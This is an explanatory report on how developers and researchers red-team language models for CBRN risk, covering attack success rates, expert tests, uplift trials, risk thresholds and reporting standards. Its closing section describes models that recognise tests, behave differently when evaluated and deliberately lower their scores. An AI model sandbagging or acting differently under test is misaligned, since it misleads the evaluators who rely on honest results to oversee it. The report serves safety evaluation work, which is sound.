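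Microsoft learned of OpenAI's GPT-4 in October 2022 and expected several of its products to use the model. More than 20 of its specialists, in fields including law, policy, engineering and security, probed the base model without any Microsoft safeguards. They wanted to find as many risks and kinds of failure as possible and identify areas that needed further investigation. Without waiting for these testers to find a national security problem, Microsoft also gave a small group of national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them about what they found.

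The second round tested Bing Chat with Microsoft's safeguards in place. More than 50 specialists worked in weekly sprints, testing that week's priority features and risks. They passed their results to the teams responsible for measuring and reducing the risks. This round was more targeted because the testers already had a list of risks from the base model, but they still found a series of new ones. Microsoft then changed its priorities to investigate them.

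A search assistant can fail in ways that a base model can't, so the new risks don't necessarily mean that the first round was careless. But Microsoft would have missed them if it had tested only the risks on its original list. Weekly planning let it act on the discoveries while the product was still in development.

The case is limited evidence for two-stage testing. The account comes from an industry body that Microsoft belongs to, and it doesn't identify the new risks or give their number. Microsoft also didn't run a comparison in which specialists tested the product without a broad first round, so the case can't show how much the first round improved the second. It does support keeping a test plan open to revision.

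According to Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI worked in a similar way on GPT-4, starting with a hypothesis about which areas were most dangerous, then testing them and adjusting. It recruited 41 outside experts in subjects ranging from chemistry and nuclear risks to education and law. OpenAI chose these areas partly because earlier systems had shown risks there, and partly because users were increasingly interested in applying language models to them.

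### What published guidance recommends

NIST, OpenAI and Microsoft have set out how they think testers should choose priorities. NIST's guidance is voluntary and provisional. The agency released it as a second draft in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). OpenAI and Microsoft describe what they do in their own work.

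| | NIST | OpenAI (Ahmad and colleagues) | Microsoft (Bullwinkel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | An actor, a harmful task and the model's possible role in it | Open questions about the model and who could be harmed | The damage that the product could do |
| **What raises a priority** | Severe harm, a large increase over existing tools, and a model likely to remove a barrier | Growing capabilities, past problems, context and expected uses | What the system can do and where people use it |
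| **Use of cheap tests** | Show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that it needs a closer look | Save people's time for the most valuable work | Cover more risks and estimate how often a failure occurs |

None of the three ranks harms mainly by failure rate. NIST comes closest to the expected-harm rule, since it asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat. For chemical and biological threats, it recommends choosing scenarios at several scales of harm and comparing them on the three factors in the table. The chatbot's expected-harm figures leave out one of those factors, which NIST calls the counterfactual effect, so they count every harmful answer as added harm even when the user could have found the same information elsewhere. For example, a model adds little risk by helping skilled attackers obtain an industrial chemical that they can already get legally.

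Ahmad and colleagues give more weight to uncertainty. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen early results and know how the model was made, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The priorities depend on the product. For GPT-4, they included natural sciences, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power, while misleading pictures and bias were more important for DALL-E 3, which makes images. OpenAI decides whether people or automated tests cover an area based on how far it trusts the existing tests. Ahmad and colleagues expect better automation to free human testers for the "highest value areas", but they don't say how to measure that value.

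Bullwinkel and colleagues count accidental harm to ordinary users as well as deliberate misuse. They consider the same harmful content probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to break the system than when it reaches someone who was. An expected-harm score that counts only malicious requests would leave out this accidental harm.

The biggest practical difference is over when a team can skip CBRN testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues would let a team skip it for a small model, whereas NIST recommends looking for evidence first, either from inexpensive tests or from a comparison with a similar model that is already in use and has been studied. If the studied model poses a manageable risk and the new one scores lower on relevant questions, the team may not need its own laboratory trial. NIST's approach is safer because size is only a rough guide to a model's knowledge, and a few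 hundred automated questions cost little to run.

The accounts agree that existing categories of harm aren't enough. When Microsoft's red team noticed that newer models might be more persuasive, it built and tested an automated telephone-style scammer using a language model and ordinary speech software. Bullwinkel and colleagues use this case to argue that benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, and that red teams should also look for new ones.

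### Weaknesses that the first stage misses

Specialists can correct a false alarm from the first stage when they examine the category, but they won't catch a missed weakness if the team never sends them that category. NIST therefore advises developers to minimise false negatives (wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability) in chemical and biological evaluations, and to err on the side of caution when results from different tests conflict.

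Suppose the broad pass flags 80% of the categories that have a serious weakness, and specialists find 90% of the weaknesses in the categories they receive. Together they find 72% of the weaknesses. Better specialists could raise that to 80% at most, since the other 20% of weak categories never reach them. Once the specialists are good, the team gains more by improving the broad pass or by sending some categories straight to the specialists.

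More prompts help only when the sample was too small. They don't help if the prompts leave out the attack that would work, or if the grader often misses harmful answers in the category being tested, as FAR.AI's graders did in biology. Sending GPT-5.4 ten times as many single-turn prompts would not have revealed the weakness that Cisco found in longer conversations.

Teams can also misjudge how well their first stage works if specialists check only the categories it flags. Suppose the first stage flags 10 cells in a grid of 50, and specialists confirm serious weaknesses in 8 of them. The first stage appears to have caught every weakness, because specialists haven't tested the other 40 cells. They then test 10 of those 40, chosen at random, and find weaknesses in 3. That suggests about 12 of the 40 are weak, which would mean the first stage caught only 8 of roughly 20 weak cells. The estimate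 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 24 missed cells, but the team couldn't have made one from the flagged cells alone.

This is the main reason to reserve some expert time for categories that looked safe. A team might reserve a fifth of it, although the right share depends on how harmful a missed weakness would be and how much the team trusts its first stage. It could use part of that time on the most severe harms and the rest on categories chosen at random. The random sample helps the team estimate how many weaknesses the first stage misses, because categories that testers pick on a hunch aren't representative of the rest.

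Specialists will usually find less in categories that appear safe than in flagged ones, so a team with only a few days of expert time may prefer to spend nearly all of it on known problems. It can still use the remaining time to check a different set of apparently safe categories with each release.

For the invented chatbot, nuclear is the obvious category to test in depth. It has the best record in the profile, with no failures in 300 prompts, but that record would be much weaker evidence of safety if the prompts came from only a few templates. A nuclear security specialist could read the prompts in a morning and judge whether they resemble what a smuggler would ask. If they don't, the specialist should write a few dozen that do before the team treats the category as safe.

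## Expert tests and uplift trials in the CBRN domains

Specialists who receive a CBRN domain have three main kinds of test, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What happens | What it adds to an attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge and troubleshooting questions** | The model answers technical questions, and testers compare its score with experts' scores | Whether the model has expertise worth extracting |
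| **Specialist red teaming** | Experts question the model at length and judge its answers | Whether harmful-looking answers are right, and where the advice breaks down |
| **Uplift trial** | Some novices attempt a task with the model and others without it | Whether access to the model changes what people can do |

Uplift trials were rare until recently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial for only one, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. A trial this small can reliably detect only very large effects.

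### Knowledge and troubleshooting tests

OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the know-how people normally pick up by doing the work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports four tests of whether the model can work out what went wrong in a biological procedure. For three of them, the threshold is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts reach. For the tacit knowledge test, it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

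| Test | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virology troubleshooting** | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| **Published protocols** | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| **Tacit knowledge** | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| **Unpublished protocols** | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Whether Astra reaches the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Its raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, below the threshold of 48 (80%). OpenAI also calculates an upper limit of 54 by counting as correct the 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refusals out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

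In a susceptibility profile, those 16 refusals would be evidence that the safeguards work, but in a capability test they hide what the model can do. A team that uses a protected model's raw score as its capability check could therefore conclude that the model lacks a capability when the safeguards are only blocking its answers.

Tests like these also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI thinks that the tacit knowledge and unpublished protocol tests may have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring both.

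### How developers set chemical and biological levels

Developers use these results to assign each model a risk level, which determines the safeguards it needs. OpenAI has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

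Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds above, so OpenAI treats it as High to be cautious, but accepts that laboratory trials might change that conclusion. Astra fell short on all four tests for Critical, in which a model must predict the results of unpublished experiments on proteins and viruses. The thresholds for those tests are preliminary and rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also relies mainly on biology to set the level for the whole category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model that is unusually strong in chemistry could therefore be rated too low.

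Anthropic draws a similar line between known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, but the system card reproduced in *Claude Fable 5* describes this judgement as much less clear than those for earlier models. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

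The CB-2 decision depends heavily on specialist red teaming. According to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's case is mostly that the model failed to give strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance when people tested it. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1 was released.

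Relying on people is reasonable for a question like this. In one of SecureBio's tests, Astra gave an answer that earned full marks under the grading criteria, but expert reviewers doubted that it would be efficient or reliable in practice. A grader following the criteria alone would have missed that. But outsiders can't easily check an expert's verdict, and a model may appear weak because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities.

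Trials can make such judgements more concrete. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology uplift trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6.

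Neither company's levels cover radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon's safety threshold covers all four CBRN domains, and so does its largest uplift study.

### The Amazon and Nemesys Insights study

In July 2026, Amazon and Nemesys Insights, the firm that had earlier tested Nova for radiological and nuclear risk, published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. It reports a trial in which novices wrote attack plans with and without an unreleased model, and nobody carried out the plans. Seven of the paper's eleven authors worked at Amazon during the research, so this is a developer's study of its own model, with help from outside specialists.

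The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and vetted over 2,000 who registered. For the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum. The researchers wanted to exclude people who couldn't act on the model's advice and people who might not need it, so the results provide little evidence about trained scientists.

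Participants worked in three groups.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossover** | Write a plan using a search engine | Revise it with the model | 178 |
| **Control** | Write a plan using a search engine | None | 178 |
| **Model from the start** | Write a plan with the model | None | 175 |

The researchers measured uplift in two ways. For plans made from scratch, they compared the third group with everyone who used a search engine on the first day. For revised plans, they compared each crossover participant's second version with the first.

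The comparison of revised plans probably overstates the model's contribution. Crossover participants had four extra hours as well as the model, and they might have improved their plans with the extra time alone. No group revised its plans without the model. Asking the control group back for a second day with the search engine would have provided that comparison.

At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, without being told whether its writer had used the model. Technical experts judged the science, and operational experts judged matters such as how likely the authorities were to stop the plot. If two scores differed too much, another expert joined them. Staff removed remarks that would have revealed the model's involvement, but graders may still have recognised its writing style.

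The main test was whether the model gave material uplift. The rule required an improvement on at least one measure, such as the accuracy of one stage of the plan, that met two conditions:

1. It was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
2. It was at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Both conditions had to hold for plans made from scratch and for revised plans.

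### Results by domain

The expert-level column below shows how often graders rated the model's instruction at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The next column shows the graders' average estimate of the chance that an assisted plan would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear domain, the material. The study compared that estimate with the success rate of real plots.

| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical threshold |
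|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical** | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| **Biological** | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| **Radiological** | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| **Nuclear** | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often in the chemical and radiological domains, but the study found material uplift only in the radiological domain. Good instruction may add little if people can find something equivalent with a search engine, or if their plans fail for other reasons. When participants revised their chemical plans with the model, the plans did improve on operational measures, but not on technical ones.

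In Enkrypt's tests, attacks on models succeeded less often for radiological requests than for chemical or biological ones. A team that chose its uplift trials by attack success rate alone might therefore have skipped the radiological domain, where this model helped most.

The historical thresholds make the radiological result look stronger than it would on a common scale. The radiological threshold is low because only 3 of 42 known plots (7%) led to an attack, compared with 214 of 387 chemical plots (55%). The chemical plans, at 11%, would have passed the radiological threshold. Still, the graders' radiological estimate of 23% is too high to be explained by the small number of plots. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 42 runs from about 2% to 19%.

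The biological result depends on which experts' estimate is used. Technical experts put the chance that an assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. The study used the lower figure, which was below its 4% threshold. There is a good argument for that choice, since a plan fails if its science fails, but a gap this wide shows how uncertain such estimates are.

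The study could also have missed real uplift in the domains where it found "no material uplift". Suppose the correction for 20 comparisons in a domain lowered the significance level from 5% to 0.25%, and scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. With the chemical groups of 45 people using the model and 92 without it, a true 10-point improvement in plans made from scratch would reach significance only about 40% of the time. A positive finding is even less likely because revised plans must also improve significantly. Such a strict rule makes the positive radiological result more credible, but it also makes the three negative results weaker evidence that the model gives no uplift.

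### Checking the counts and the rule

The study reports 527 participants, but its group sizes add up to 531, and it does not explain the difference. It also reports 67 experts but lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, which makes 78. Probably 11 people graded both radiological and nuclear plans and were counted twice, since the paper mentions that these experts largely overlapped. Neither discrepancy is big enough to affect the conclusions.

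More importantly, it is unclear whether the radiological result met the study's own rule for material uplift, which requires uplift both for plans made from scratch and for revised plans. The summary table marks the domain as having material uplift, but the text describes significant uplift only for plans made from scratch, and the recommendations also mention only that kind. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model a 28% average chance of delivery, but gave revised plans only 17%. This gap makes it harder to assume that revision also helped, though it isn't conclusive because the revised plans may have started from a lower score.

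If only one kind met the rule, Amazon acted on a weaker result than its rule required. That would be sensible given a possible mass-casualty risk, but the radiological finding would then be a strong warning sign rather than a confirmed breach.

### The fix and the retest

Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding adversarial examples on the relevant subjects to the model's training data and updating the content filter. It then retested the model under the same framework and reports that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

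An earlier report on one of Amazon's models, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026), appears to describe the same study, an uplift study by Nemesys that found a problem only in the radiological domain. It mentions extra monitoring as well as the stronger filters. However, it puts the number of participants at nearly 800 and calls the study independent, which overstates its independence because Amazon's own staff helped to run it.

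Their report also shows why a team can't rely on knowledge tests alone. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a virology test, above the expert virologists' average of 22.1%, yet the uplift study found no material uplift in biology. All six of the automated CBRN tests in the report were about chemistry or biology, so none could have revealed the radiological problem.

The low results in the other three domains could mean that the existing safety systems work, as Krishna and colleagues conclude, or that the model could provide little useful help even without them.

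The retest is good practice, but Amazon reports no figures for it. Its size matters because a smaller study is easier to pass under a rule that requires statistical significance. Using the same invented assumptions as before, a study with the original radiological groups (35 people with the model and 85 without) would detect a true 15-point improvement about 76% of the time. With a third as many people, the chance falls to about 20%, so a model with no fix would usually pass. A better rule would require the whole range of plausible effects to lie below the threshold.

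Amazon also changed the training and the filter together, so outsiders can't tell which of them helped, which matters to a company that uses the model with other filters. The retest followed the same framework, so it presumably involved novices asking for help in ordinary ways and would not show whether a skilled attacker could get round the new filter. A red team should therefore rerun its radiological attacks and their benign twins after a fix like this.

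### A trial in a real laboratory

Experts can only estimate whether a written plan would work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model helps people with the physical work. In summer 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

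The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the success rate without models is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with models between about 1.6% and about 17%. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit in completing the three tasks, but it doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate.

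The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% probability, a trial would need about 320 people in each group. At 156 hours per person, the two groups would need about 100,000 hours of laboratory time.

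Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

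The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Test questions written by experts in technical language may overstate what a novice can get from a model, because the novice doesn't know what to ask or which answers to distrust.

Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of as part of one continuous project. These simplifications raise success rates in both groups, so their effect on the difference between the groups is hard to predict.

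Amazon's study covered planning in all four domains but relied on experts' estimates, whereas Hong and colleagues measured real laboratory work on part of one domain. Neither study found a clear benefit in biology. But Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and they caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

### What developers should report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in the documents that developers publish with their models. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, no single model report satisfied STREAM's criteria.

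The Amazon study shows why fuller reporting matters. Readers need the size of the retest to judge whether the fix worked, and the radiological scores before and after revision to check whether the domain met the rule. OpenAI's report on Astra is fuller. For each of its High tests, it gives the number of questions, the experts' scores and two versions of the model's score.

Developers can keep scenarios, prompts and answers secret. But they have little excuse for leaving out sample sizes, margins of error and the exact decision rule, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

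### Models that recognise tests

All of these tests rely on the model behaving as it would with a real user. If it recognises a test, it might refuse more often than usual, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. It might also give worse answers than it could, which would make its capability and uplift look too small. The tests could also overstate the risk if a model complied because it concluded that nobody would be harmed.

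Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*). Researchers who only search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will therefore miss some cases. Mowshowitz expects later models to get better at recognising tests and to mention it less, but he agrees with Anthropic that the problem wasn't yet distorting the results much.

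OpenAI found that Astra can deliberately lower its scores when told to, and concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model doing this in secret. This doesn't show that Astra lowered its scores in the biology tests. On three of its tests for the Critical level, OpenAI also compared Astra with a version trained not to refuse. That version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, so refusals were probably not hiding much ability. The comparison would not reveal deliberate underperformance by both versions.

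The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens negative results more than positive ones. A model that holds back can't easily produce false evidence of uplift, so this concern does little to undermine Amazon's radiological finding, but it is a reason for more caution about the other three domains. Participants in that study held 6,829 conversations with the model while working on about 350 plans, or roughly 19 per plan. Many individual questions may have looked like ordinary technical queries, but a conversation that included the invented attacker's story would have been easier to recognise as a test.

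Harmless technical questions can also reveal signs of the problem. If a model with its refusals removed answers them well but does badly on the CBRN test, it may be withholding answers it could give. Covert testing through ordinary accounts, as in the US Government Accountability Office's investigation, removes some of the other clues that a test is under way. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may be less capable on weapons questions than on related civilian ones, and a covert tester's requests can still sound artificial.
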